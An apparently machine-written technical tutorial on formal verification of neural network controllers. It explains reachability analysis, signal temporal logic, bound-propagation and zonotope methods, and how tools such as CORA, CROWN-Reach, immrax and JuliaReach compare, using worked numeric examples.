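# Reachability analysis and signal temporal logic for training and checking neural network controllers

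## What is a neural network controller, and what would a guarantee about it say?

A neural network controller is a trained network that takes measurements of a physical system and outputs the next command, such as an acceleration for a car or a torque for a robot joint. Engineers train these networks by reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour over many trials, or by having them imitate a controller that already works. Both methods produce a large set of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them how the system will behave. In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang and Johnson (2018) point out that even a well-trained network can respond wrongly to a slight change in its input, which could make the whole control system unsafe.

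Researchers address this problem with reachability analysis and signal temporal logic (STL), both of which can help train and check controllers. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the controlled system can enter. STL is a formal language for timed requirements, such as "always within 5 s" or "eventually within 10 s". It also assigns each run of the system a number for how well the run meets the requirement.

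### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant, and describe it with a differential equation in continuous time or a difference equation in discrete steps. Its state is the list of numbers, typically positions, speeds and angles, that together with the inputs determines how the plant will move. In discrete time, the plant's equation is x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state and u the control input. The network Φ computes the input u(t) = Φ(x(t)), so the combined system is x(t+1) = f(x(t), Φ(x(t))). This system is called the closed loop because each command changes the state, and the changed state becomes the network's next input. Analyzing the network alone would not show whether the system is safe, since the same network may work well with one plant and badly with another.

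Real plants change continuously, but a network needs time to compute. Xiang and Johnson therefore let the controller update its output only at discrete sampling instants and hold it constant in between, which is called sample-and-hold. The plant's state keeps changing between samples, while the command stays based on the last sampled state.

The choice between sample-and-hold and continuous control can change the outcome of an analysis. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of a yearly competition among tools that analyse closed loops with neural network controllers. In one problem, a pendulum must enter a given range of angles within half a second and stay there until the end of the first second. Three tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach) proved that the controller succeeds under sample-and-hold. The fourth, immrax, treats the network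 as responding continuously. Under that assumption, its developers found a starting state from which the pendulum reaches the range too late.

Adaptive cruise control, another problem in the same competition, shows all the parts together. A car keeps to a set speed while staying a safe distance behind the car in front. The state consists of six numbers, and the problem fixes a range for each at the start:

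| | Lead car | Own car |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |

In both cars the acceleration a follows the commanded acceleration c with a lag: da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v², where v is the speed and the last term models air drag. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the set speed (30), the desired time gap (1.4 s), the own car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed; the last three come from the six numbers. It updates its output, the own car's commanded acceleration, every 0.1 s.

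The lead car now brakes, with a commanded acceleration of −2. For the next 5 s, or 50 control periods, the distance between the cars must never fall below 10 + 1.4 × (the controlled car's speed). The distance starts between 79 and 100, and the safe distance starts at about 52, so the initial margin is at least 26.7. This rule is much stricter than "no collision", because a car at speed 30 breaks it as soon as the distance drops below 52.

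A guarantee for this loop is the statement that, from any combination of starting values in the table and with the lead car braking as described, the distance stays at or above the safe distance at every moment of the 5 s. All four tools proved this in 2026, although immrax proved it for the version with continuous response. The guarantee applies only under these conditions, so it doesn't cover a start at speed 31 or anything that happens after the 5 s.

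A much smaller loop will be useful for working things out by hand. Its state is a single number x, and its plant is x' = x + u, where x' is the state one step later. Its controller has two neurons with the ReLU activation, the function that returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x)

Only the first term is active when x is positive, and only the second when x is negative. In both cases u = −0.5x, so each step halves the state. If x starts anywhere in [1, 2], it lies in [0.5, 1] after one step, in [0.25, 0.5] after two and in [0.125, 0.25] after three. These intervals are exact, so we can measure any method that computes such sets against them.

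### What simulations can settle

Simulating a controller from many starting values, the obvious way to test it, can miss failures. Suppose that x in the small example must be at most 0.49 after two steps. Simulations from 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 1.9 all pass, and the last one ends at 0.475. But every start above 1.96 ends above 0.49. Simulating from the endpoint 2 would have exposed the failure, but the reason to expect trouble there is that the final value rises steadily with the starting value, which no number of passing runs can establish.

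In the cruise control problem, four of the six state variables vary at the start. A grid with 100 values for each of them needs 100 million runs and still leaves gaps between neighbouring points. Covering those gaps requires a bound on how far apart two neighbouring runs can drift, and a calculation that uses such a bound already deals with sets of states. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) class sampling as a form of falsification, the search for one trajectory that violates the specification. They note that industry uses it widely because it scales, but that it cannot provide formal guarantees.

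A single run that violates a safety claim is enough to refute it. In the competition's double-pendulum problem, one of the two controllers must keep two angles and two angular velocities between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 s. CROWN-Reach disproved this claim with a single run from the corner of the start set where all four equal 1.3. A simulator solves the differential equation only approximately, so a narrow violation could be a rounding artefact. CORA's developers recompute each violating run with sets that enclose the numerical error because, as Sasaki and colleagues put it, "simulations are not sound".

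### Reachable sets and the three verdicts

The reachable set at time t is the set of all states that the closed loop can be in at that time, given any permitted starting state and any permitted sequence of disturbances. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) models the disturbance as an extra input w(t), which can take any value in a fixed box at each step and represents modelling errors as well as outside forces. The loop is safe over a period exactly when no reachable set in that period contains an unsafe state.

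Computing these sets exactly is intractable for most control loops that contain a neural network. Tools instead compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and is usually larger. This is enough to prove safety because, as Xiang and Johnson argue, if the computed set contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set inside it.

A method is sound if it never declares a false property true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "don't know" would be sound. It is harder to compute sets tight enough to prove a property, and the feedback loop adds to the difficulty. Everett (2021) observes in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that the network's outputs influence its inputs at the next step, so any looseness in the bounds compounds over time.

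An analysis can end in one of three ways. To illustrate them with the small example, suppose a tool encloses the true set after one step, [0.5, 1], in the looser interval [0, 1.5].

- **Verified.** The requirement is x ≤ 1.6. The whole of [0, 1.5] satisfies it, so every run does.
- **Falsified.** The requirement is x ≤ 0.9. The run from 2 arrives at 1 and breaks it.
- **Unknown.** The requirement is x ≤ 1.2. Every real run meets it, but the computed interval extends to 1.5, so there is no proof, and a search for a bad run will find none.

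An "unknown" result therefore leaves open whether the system is safe. Trapiello and colleagues describe "one-sided guarantees": if the over-approximation meets the specification, so does the loop, but if the over-approximation violates it, the loop may or may not. In the competition, CORA returned "unknown" for the other double-pendulum controller, which CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both verified, and JuliaReach returned "unknown" for a quadrotor that CORA and CROWN-Reach verified. In both cases, one tool was too imprecise at its chosen settings. A spacecraft-docking problem remains open after CORA and JuliaReach both tried it. Its simulated runs look well behaved, but they don't settle whether some start breaks the speed limit.

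### Reach-avoid specifications and what they leave out

Most controllers must reach a goal as well as stay safe. A reach-avoid specification requires the system, within a fixed time horizon, to enter a goal set and stay out of unsafe sets. In the competition's navigation task, which is typical, a robot starts near the point (3, 3), must never enter the square obstacle between 1 and 2 on both axes, and must be inside a square around the origin at 6 s.

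Papers define "reach" differently. Trapiello and colleagues require the whole reachable set to lie in the goal at the final step. Akinwande and colleagues require only that each run enter the goal at some step within the horizon, which can differ between runs. With a goal of [0.2, 0.4] and a horizon of three steps, the small example meets only the second definition. Starts up to 1.6 are in the goal after two steps, and starts from 1.6 upwards are in it after three. But the reachable sets at those steps, [0.25, 0.5] and [0.125, 0.25], don't fit inside the goal. A tool that only checks whether the entire set is in the goal at some step therefore could not prove this weaker property, even with exact sets.

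All of these versions have a single clock, which starts when the system starts. If the unsafe sets may change with time, as Trapiello and colleagues allow, this clock is enough for some timed requirements. For example, to require that the pendulum's angle stay within a given range between 0.5 s and 1 s after the start, one can declare all other angles unsafe during that window and none unsafe before it. The single clock is not enough for requirements that measure time from an event, such as "Whenever the distance falls below the safe distance, restore it within 2 s", because the event comes at a different moment in each run and in some runs never comes. A reach-avoid specification also cannot express the requirement that a robot visit a charging point before its goal, unless someone adds a variable to the state that records the visit.

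STL can state all of these. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes STL as an extension of an older logic for sequences of true-or-false observations. STL attaches time intervals to "always", "eventually" and "until", and its basic statements compare a real-valued function of the state with a threshold. *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2023) notes that timed reach-avoid specifications are a subset of STL.

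STL assigns each trajectory a number called its robustness, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the number is the margin. For the requirement that x be at most 0.49 after two steps, the run from 1 ends at 0.25 and has robustness 0.24, while the run from 2 ends at 0.5 and has robustness −0.01. Each value covers only one run, so even a thousand positive values leave the starting states between the simulated ones unchecked. The reachable set after two steps, [0.25, 0.5], covers all the runs and shows that some of them fail. However, it does not record which state at one step leads to which state at the next, and requirements about the order or timing of events within a run depend on that information. Much of the work on proving STL formulas for every starting state is about how to check timed requirements using sets of states.

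### Training and checking

Robustness scores and reachable sets can be used in both training and checking. During training, while the weights are still changing, the score or the set enters the loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. A check uses the score or the set to reach a verdict on a controller whose weights are fixed. Manganaris and colleagues divide their survey the same way, between learning a control policy and verifying one.

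Verification usually comes after training. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) describes two ways this can fail. The trained controller may violate its specification, so no sound method can prove that it satisfies it. Or it may satisfy the specification, but the bounds are too loose to show it. The second problem arose in an experiment where a simple wheeled vehicle had to steer past two obstacles to a goal. One controller, an affine function of the state, avoided both obstacles in every sampled run, but its computed sets overlapped an obstacle, so its safety was not proved. A neural network controller trained with the same kind of bounds in its loss reached the goal in 24 steps, and its computed sets also stayed clear of the obstacles.

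Using a verifier during training does not verify the final controller. The loss penalises overlap with an obstacle but does not rule it out, and Chaudhury and colleagues acknowledge that a controller trained this way may still fail its specification. Each update also changes the network after the verifier has bounded its reachable sets, so the final weights need a separate check.

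## How is the set of all reachable states computed?

Most tools work through the time horizon one control period at a time. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, set out the scheme that they share:

1. Take the current set of states X, which at the beginning is the start set.
2. Compute a set U that contains every command the network outputs for some state in X.
3. Enclose every state that the plant can pass through during one control period if it starts in X and receives a constant command from U. Add this enclosure, known as a flowpipe, to the result.
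4. Enclose the states in which the plant can be at the end of the period, and use this set as the new X.
5. Return to step 2 until the horizon ends.

Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove by induction in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that such a scheme is sound. The first set contains every start state. If the set at one step contains every state reachable at that time, then a set that encloses all its successors contains every state reachable one step later. The proof holds however loose the sets are. Their tightness depends on how a tool represents X and U and how much of the relation between them it keeps.

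### Interval arithmetic

The simplest representation is one interval for each variable, which makes the set a box. In interval arithmetic, the sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], multiplication by a negative number swaps the two ends, and ReLU maps [a, b] to [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)]. Applying these rules layer by layer gives an interval for each neuron and finally one for the command.

In the small example, where x' = x + u and u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x), the start set is [1, 2]. The first neuron then outputs [1, 2] and the second outputs 0, so u lies in [−1, −0.5]. Adding x gives [0, 1.5]. Two more rounds produce the following sets:

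| Step | True set | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] |
| 3 | [0.125, 0.25] | [−1.5, 1.875] |

The true width halves at each step, but the computed width grows by a factor of 1.5, so a controller that steers every state towards zero appears unstable.

Each operation in the first step is exact. The commands fill [−1, −0.5], and [0, 1.5] is the correct range of x + u when x and u vary independently. But u depends on x. State 1 would need the command −1 to reach 0, and the network outputs that command only at state 2. In the cruise control problem, the same calculation would combine the smallest distance between the cars with the weakest braking command, even if the network brakes that weakly only at much larger distances. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*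 (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) criticises earlier methods for applying both extreme commands at every state.

### Linear bound propagation

Bounding the command by two linear functions of the state, instead of two numbers, keeps most of the relation between command and state. CROWN and its successors compute such functions for a whole network. The best-known implementation is the verifier α,β-CROWN, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains its method.

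The weighted sums in a network are linear, so only the activation functions need bounds. Suppose the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between l and h.

- If l ≥ 0, the output equals z, and both bounds are z.
- If h ≤ 0, the output is 0, and both bounds are 0.
- If l < 0 < h, the neuron can be on either side of its kink. The upper line passes through the function's values at the two end points, which gives h(z − l)/(h − l). The lower line is αz, and any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid.

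The procedure then works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound on u, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient by its upper line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient by its lower line. This gives a linear function of the neurons' inputs, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating the substitution for each earlier layer gives a linear function of the state. The maximum of this function over a box lies at a corner, which can be found from the signs of the coefficients. The procedure needs l and h for every neuron beforehand, and can compute them by treating each neuron in turn as the output. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

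When the state starts in [1, 2], neither neuron of the small controller crosses its kink, so the lower and upper bounds coincide and give u = −0.5x. The next state is x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so the computed set is [0.5, 1], which is the true set. The later steps are also exact because the state stays positive.

The lines separate when the set contains zero. From [−1, 2], the true next set is [−0.5, 1], and interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2.5]. If α is the lower slope for the first neuron and β the lower slope for the second, substitution gives

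x' ≤ (5/6 − α/2)x + 1/3 and x' ≥ (2/3 − β/2)x − 1/3.

A natural rule is to choose, for each neuron, the slope of 0 or 1 that leaves less area between the line and the ReLU function. The first neuron's input ranges over [−1, 2], mostly above zero, so α = 1. The second neuron's input ranges over [−2, 1], mostly below zero, so β = 0. The resulting set is [−1, 1], less than half as wide as the interval result. Setting β to 1 raises the lower end to −0.5 and makes the set exact, so minimizing the area for each neuron did not give the tightest set for the loop. Since every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, a tool can search for better slopes by gradient descent and stop at any time without losing soundness. The α in the verifier's name refers to this search.

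Linear bounds can cover the plant as well. Everett and colleagues consider plants whose equations are linear. To bound each coordinate of the next state from above, they use the network's upper line if a larger command raises that coordinate and its lower line if a larger command reduces it. They then maximise the resulting linear function over the current set. Li and colleagues also handle nonlinear plants by writing plant and network as one computation graph, a chain of elementary operations, each with its own linear bounds. A sine, for example, lies between suitable tangents and secants, and a product xy has planes above and below it. This works directly for plants in discrete time. A differential equation needs other methods, because its solution over a control period usually cannot be written as such a chain.

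### Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

Another way to keep the relation between state and command is to write both in terms of the same symbols. A zonotope is the set of all points c + ζ₁g₁ + … + ζₚgₚ, where c is the centre, the vectors g are called generators, and each symbol ζ ranges over [−1, 1]. The start set [1, 2] is x = 1.5 + 0.5ζ. The controller halves the state and reverses its sign, so u = −0.75 − 0.25ζ. Since x and u share ζ, their sum is 0.75 + 0.25ζ, which is [0.5, 1]. Trapiello and colleagues base their whole method on shared symbols, so that linear dependencies are preserved when sets pass between the network and the plant.

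Zonotopes pass through weighted sums exactly, but a ReLU neuron with l < 0 < h again needs an approximation. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard one, which replaces the neuron by the line hz/(h − l) plus an offset of −hl/(2(h − l)). The error is at most the size of the offset in either direction, and a new symbol represents it. For the input range [−1, 2], this gives 2z/3 + 1/3 with an error of up to 1/3. This is the special case of linear bounds in which the two lines are parallel. In the small example, the two offsets cancel and the errors add up to 1/3, so the next state is 0.5x ± 1/3 and the set is about [−0.83, 1.33].

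Zonotopes are convex and symmetric about their centres, but the outputs of a network over a set of inputs usually form a more complicated shape. CORA, a reachability tool written in MATLAB, therefore uses polynomial zonotopes, which can be curved and non-convex because their symbols may also appear as powers and products, such as ζ₁³ζ₂. Polynomial zonotopes also let CORA approximate a neuron by a quadratic function. Kochdumper and colleagues choose the parabola h(z − l)²/(h − l)², which touches zero at z = l and equals h at z = h. For the range [−1, 2], the ReLU function lies at most 2/9 below this curve and at most 1/8 above it, giving a band 0.35 wide, compared with 0.67 for the straight line.

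Here are the results for a single step of the small example from [−1, 2]:

| Method | Next set | Width |
|---|---|---|
| True set | [−0.5, 1] | 1.5 |
| Interval arithmetic | [−2, 2.5] | 4.5 |
| Zonotope | [−0.83, 1.33] | 2.17 |
| Linear bounds, lower slopes 1 and 0 | [−1, 1] | 2 |
| Quadratic approximation of both neurons | [−0.78, 1.11] | 1.9 |
| Linear bounds, both lower slopes 1 | [−0.5, 1] | 1.5 |

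This ranking doesn't hold in general. The controller here happens to be linear overall, which favours straight lines. With quadratic approximation, each layer multiplies symbols and makes the representation longer. Tools shorten it by merging small terms into independent error terms, which again loses some of the relation. For a set of aircraft-collision networks with six hidden layers, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratic functions in the first two layers and straight lines in the rest.

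### Enclosing the plant over one control period

Once the commands are bounded, a tool must compute where the plant can go before the next sample. Checking only the end of the period could miss a trajectory that enters an unsafe set and leaves it between two samples.

The most common method uses Taylor models. A Taylor model of a function is a polynomial p and a remainder interval I such that the function's value at every point of a given box lies in p + I. Here the function gives the state at time t for each start state x₀. For example, the small plant's equation x' = x + u follows from dx/dt = u when the controller holds u for one second. For start states x₀ in [1, 2], the state during that second is x(t) = x₀ − 0.5x₀t. This polynomial is exact for all of those start states throughout the second, so the remainder is zero. At t = 1 it gives 0.5x₀.

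Other plants need a remainder, which bounds the error of the polynomial approximation. For example, the equation dx/dt = −x has the solution x₀e^(−t), which can be approximated by the polynomial x₀(1 − t + t²/2). For x₀ in [1, 2], the error is at most t³/3, which is about 0.0003 after 0.1 s and 0.33 after 1 s. Tools keep the error small by dividing a control period into shorter steps or raising the degree of the polynomial.

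Most plants have no formula for the solution, so a tool has to prove that its remainder is large enough. It writes the differential equation in integral form, x(t) = x₀ + ∫ f(x(s), u) ds, and substitutes the polynomial plus a trial remainder for x(s). If the result lies within that same polynomial plus remainder, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution does too. If it doesn't, the tool tries a wider remainder or a shorter step.

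Raising the degree of a Taylor polynomial doesn't always help when the set is wide. A Taylor expansion converges only within a disc around its centre, and the disc extends to the nearest point in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. For 1/(1 + 25x²), that point is 0.2 away from zero. Xie and Alanwar enclosed this function on [−1, 1] with a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 and obtained a set 30 million times wider than the true range, and a higher degree made the set even wider. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which they fitted to the whole interval instead of its centre, gave a set 1.3 times as wide as the true range. The problem particularly affects smooth switches between control modes, because the points where the function becomes infinite move closer as the switch becomes sharper.

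The Chebyshev version proved some closed-loop specifications that had previously come out as unknown. For plants with purely polynomial equations, the two methods gave identical results because neither needs to approximate anything. These proofs apply to a discrete-time version of the plant, obtained from a standard numerical integration formula. Extending them to continuous time also requires bounding that formula's error.

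immrax, one of the four tools in the 2026 competition, does without flowpipes. According to Sasaki and colleagues, it embeds the closed loop in a larger system, and a single trajectory of this system yields an over-approximation of the reachable set. In the interval version, the larger system has two variables for each state variable, the lower and the upper end of its interval. The lower end moves at the lowest rate that the closed loop allows anywhere on the lower face of the box, and the upper end moves at the highest rate on the upper face. Solving this doubled equation once gives a box for every moment up to the horizon.

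Because immrax assumes that the network responds continuously, the small loop becomes dx/dt = −0.5x. With one variable, each face is a single point, so the ends of [1, 2] follow the equation and reach about 0.61 and 1.21 after one second. This interval is exact for continuous response, but the answer under sample-and-hold is [0.5, 1].

### How tools join the two parts

The first tools for such loops, from about 2019, differ mainly in how their plant analysis accounts for the command's dependence on the state. Verisig made the network part of the dynamics. The sigmoid activation function solves a simple differential equation, so a network of sigmoids can be rewritten as extra dynamics of a kind that plant analysis tools already handle. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, point out two drawbacks: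 the number of dimensions grows with the number of neurons, and the method does not apply to ReLU.

The tool Sherlock (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) instead replaced the entire network with one polynomial and an error bound. ReachNN did the same with Bernstein polynomials, which it built from samples of the network. According to Wang and colleagues, methods of this kind were limited to a few dimensions because they had to sample the input space. NNV connected two existing analyses, one for networks and one for plants, but lost the dependence each time it switched between them.

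POLAR and Verisig 2.0 pass Taylor models through the network layer by layer, so the command remains a polynomial in the start state plus a remainder. POLAR's successor, POLAR-Express, has a special rule for bounding ReLU with a Bernstein polynomial. The Bernstein polynomial of a convex function never lies below the function, so it is an upper bound for ReLU. The gap between the two is largest at zero, so subtracting the gap at zero from the polynomial gives a valid lower bound. With degree one, the result is the zonotope band described above. With degree two, the band's width for the range [−1, 2] falls from 0.67 to 0.44.

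The four tools in the 2026 competition combine these ingredients as follows:

| Tool | Network | Plant | Link between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Polynomial zonotopes | Shared symbols |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds | Taylor models | Command bounded by linear functions of the state |
| immrax | Linear bounds | Embedding system | One differential equation for the whole loop |
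| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models | Conversion in both directions |

CORA holds the command constant by adding it to the plant's state as an extra variable whose rate of change is zero. The start set for each period is then a set of pairs (x, u). In the small example, shared symbols make this set the line segment (1.5 + 0.5ζ, −0.75 − 0.25ζ), whereas separate intervals would make it a full rectangle. At the end of the period, CORA drops the command and keeps the state. Sasaki and colleagues add that CORA can automatically refine its approximations of individual neurons when a set is too loose.

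**CROWN-Reach** takes its linear bounds from the same software library as α,β-CROWN and its Taylor models from Flow*, an older tool for analyzing plants without neural networks. Wang and colleagues had used nearly the same components as a baseline, but they passed only the range of commands to Flow*, which loses the command's dependence on the state, as intervals do. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds with the Taylor models symbolically, so it still has this dependence when the plant analysis begins.

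Besides the interval version, **immrax** offers an algorithm that encloses the state in a polytope, a set with flat faces that can point in any direction. It builds the embedding system from a linearisation around one central trajectory. In this version, the linear bounds on the network have equal slopes.

**JuliaReach** converts between Taylor models and zonotopes in every period, and Schilling and colleagues designed the conversion to lose little precision. A Taylor model can contain curved terms, which a zonotope cannot represent, so they keep the linear part exactly and enclose the rest in a box. For example, the term 0.6ζ² ranges from 0 to 0.6, so it becomes 0.3 ± 0.3. A zonotope that consists of a linear part plus a box converts back into a Taylor model without loss. Instead of converting the state back, JuliaReach keeps its Taylor model from the previous period and replaces only the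 commands, which preserves relations among the state variables, such as that between position and speed.

Researchers disagree about how much these links achieve. Kochdumper and colleagues say that JuliaReach loses dependencies when it encloses Taylor models in zonotopes. Wang and colleagues class both JuliaReach and CORA as tools that enclose only the range of states, because the sets these tools compute are not functions of the original start state. This criticism of CORA is narrower than it sounds, because CORA's shared symbols preserve the link between state and command within each period. The interval calculation failed because it lost that link.

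### Separating the errors

An over-approximation can be too large for several reasons, each with a different remedy. The small example shows two of them. When the initial set is [1, 2], interval arithmetic treats both neurons exactly, so all the excess comes from losing the correlation between x and u. When the initial set is [−1, 2], linear bounds keep the correlation, and the excess in [−1, 1] comes from relaxing the neurons. The plant adds no error in either case. For a nonlinear plant, truncating the Taylor expansion adds a third error.

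The fourth error, the wrapping effect, occurs only in two or more dimensions. Suppose a plant rotates its state by 45 degrees in each step, and the start set is a square of side 2 centered on the origin. After one step, the true set is the same square standing on its corner. A tool that allows only upright boxes must enclose it in a square about 1.41 times as wide. The next step rotates this larger square, and the tool must enclose it in a still larger one. After eight steps, the plant has completed a full rotation and the true set is the original square, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. This growth occurs even though no correlation between state and command is involved and each box is the smallest upright one that encloses the rotated box before it.

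*Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) similarly distinguishes shape mismatch, where the permitted shape doesn't fit the true set, from propagation error, which comes from the approximations used to propagate a set through the loop. To reduce the mismatch, the method adapts the directions of a polytope's faces at each step. It derives the new directions from the network's weights and the plant's equations, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

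Wrapping also affects Taylor models. Their polynomial part records dependencies, but the remainder is a box, and each layer transforms it and encloses it in a new box. POLAR-Express instead stores each remainder as the original box and the product of all the matrices applied since, and computes an interval only at the end. In the rotation example, the product of the eight matrices is the identity, so this method would return the original square.

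The errors also interact, so a more accurate polynomial can produce a larger output error. Wang and colleagues compare two polynomial approximations of the sigmoid function, the first with an error band a little over half as wide as the second's. When the input is a Taylor model with its own remainder, the first approximation gives an output remainder of about ±0.047 and the second gives ±0.025. The first polynomial has steeper terms, which amplify the error already in the input. POLAR-Express therefore tries more than one polynomial for each activation function and selects the one that gives the smallest error after it is combined with the input.

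### Splitting

Smaller sets reduce most of these errors. A tool can split the start set into parts, analyse each part, and combine the results. If the small example starts from [−1, 2] and the tool splits at zero, each neuron stays on one side of its kink in each part. Linear bounds then give [−0.5, 0] and [0, 1]. Together these are exactly the true set, regardless of the slopes the tool would have chosen without the split.

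Splitting also tightens intervals, but more slowly. After the same split, interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2], which is still twice as wide as it should be, because it loses the correlation within each part. Cutting the original start set [1, 2] into ten equal parts reduces the first result from [0, 1.5] to [0.45, 1.05]. Each part still grows by a factor of 1.5 in every later step, so a longer horizon needs finer parts. Tracking more accurately how the command depends on the state often saves more computation than splitting more finely.

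Everett and colleagues make the opposite trade, using linear bounds that are looser than those of an earlier method but much faster to compute. The earlier method relied on semidefinite programming, a more computationally demanding kind of optimisation. The time saved can be used for splitting, and in one of their comparisons, the split version reduced the excess tenfold in half the time.

Branch and bound splits a box only where the bounds are inconclusive. In the version Li and colleagues describe, the verifier first searches for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting points. If it finds none, it bounds the property over the entire box. If these bounds are inconclusive, it cuts the box in two and bounds each half. It discards every part where the bounds prove the property and keeps splitting the others, thousands at a time on a graphics processor. The property is verified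 when no parts remain. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown".

The simplest rule for choosing where to cut a box is to halve its longest side. Another rule multiplies the length of each side by the size of its coefficient in the linear lower bound, and halves the side with the largest product. In the cruise control problem, the lead car's position varies by 20 and its speed by only 0.2, so the first rule would cut the position repeatedly, while the second would cut the speed first if its coefficient were more than a hundred times the position's.

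A verifier can split a neuron instead of the input box, treating "the neuron's input is at least zero" and "the neuron's input is at most zero" as separate cases. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to the extra parameters that account for these cases. For the small controller, splitting a neuron is the same as cutting the input box at x = 0. In a deep network, the boundary between the two cases is usually a bent surface that no cut along the axes would follow.

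Splitting every such neuron makes the analysis of a ReLU network exact. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) computes exact reachable sets for linear plants with a related set representation. But each split can double the number of convex pieces, and in a closed loop the pieces from one period are the inputs to the next. Kochdumper and colleagues report that early exact methods had to merge their pieces into convex hulls or boxes to limit their number, which often made the sets much larger.

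### Step by step or all at once

The scheme at the start of this section computes each set from the previous one. A tool can also compose the closed loop's equation with itself and bound the state after several steps directly from the start set. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, call the first approach concrete and the second symbolic. Symbolic analysis, or unrolling, avoids the wrapping effect because it doesn't compute simplified sets for the steps in between. For the rotating plant, unrolling eight steps gives the original square.

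Entesari and Fazlyab show how to unroll a linear plant with a ReLU controller into a form that ordinary network verifiers accept. Any number x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so the layers can carry the state alongside the controller's own neurons. One step of the loop becomes one ReLU network, and ten steps become a network ten times as deep. Unrolling also makes splitting easier, because the start set is a box, whereas the intermediate sets are polytopes, which are awkward to divide and take a lot of computation to bound. For each face of the final polytope, branch and bound cuts the box until the face's position is known to the required accuracy.

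The amount of computation grows with the number of unrolled steps, exponentially in the worst case, because each step adds another copy of the network and the plant. A single pass of linear bounds through a very deep network is also not always tighter, since every additional neuron with an uncertain sign adds its own relaxation.

Sidrane and Tumova combine the two approaches automatically within a time budget. Their algorithm computes the set after one step, then the set after two steps directly from the initial set, then after three, and so on, until it estimates that one more step would exceed the budget. It then proceeds in jumps of the length it has reached, each starting from the last computed set. Tight early sets are particularly valuable here because an error in them would grow through the rest of the horizon.

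They tested the algorithm on a pendulum, a simple car and a cart with a rotating weight, all in discrete time and with ReLU controllers. The true reachable sets were unknown, so they measured how much larger the computed sets were than a box around a million simulated states. For a similar excess, the algorithm needed 20 to 70 per cent less time than an earlier hand-tuned mixture of steps and jumps. Larger budgets usually gave tighter sets, but not always, because a short jump from a tight set can give a tighter result than a long jump from a loose one.

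## How are unsafe starting states found by working backwards?

Backward analysis starts with a target, such as the unsafe states, and computes the backward reachable set, which contains every state from which the system enters the target. In the small example, x must be at most 0.49 after two steps. Each step halves the state, so the violating states were above 0.98 one step earlier and above 1.96 at the start. This identifies which permitted starting states fail, whereas forward analysis, which computes where those states lead, showed only that some of them do.

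These starts fail under one controller, but a different controller might make them safe. If commands can range from −1 to 1, the plant x' = x + u can lower the state by at most 2 in two steps, so only starts above 2.49 fail under every controller. Checking a trained controller requires the unsafe set for that controller, which begins at 1.96. Retraining cannot prevent failures from starts in the set that begins at 2.49.

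With disturbances, starting states that may reach the target have to be distinguished from those that must. Suppose the small loop becomes x' = 0.5x + w, where w can be anything between −0.05 and 0.05, and the target is [0.2, 0.4]. The system may enter the target in one step from any state in [0.3, 0.9], but it must do so only from states in [0.5, 0.7]. If the target is unsafe, Akinwande and colleagues over-approximate the "may" set, because leaving out a dangerous start would make the analysis unsound. If the target is a goal, they need the "must" set, and the computed set has to lie inside the true one.

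### Going back through a network

ReLU maps every negative number to zero, so many states can produce the same command, and the network has no inverse that computes the state from the command. Tools therefore analyze the network in the forward direction and search for states whose successors lie in the target.

Akinwande and colleagues turn this search into an optimisation problem. For each state variable, they find the smallest and largest values among all states that can enter the target in one step. These limits form a box around the backward reachable set. The constraints include a binary variable for each ReLU neuron whose input could be positive or negative, and piecewise linear bounds on the plant's nonlinear terms.

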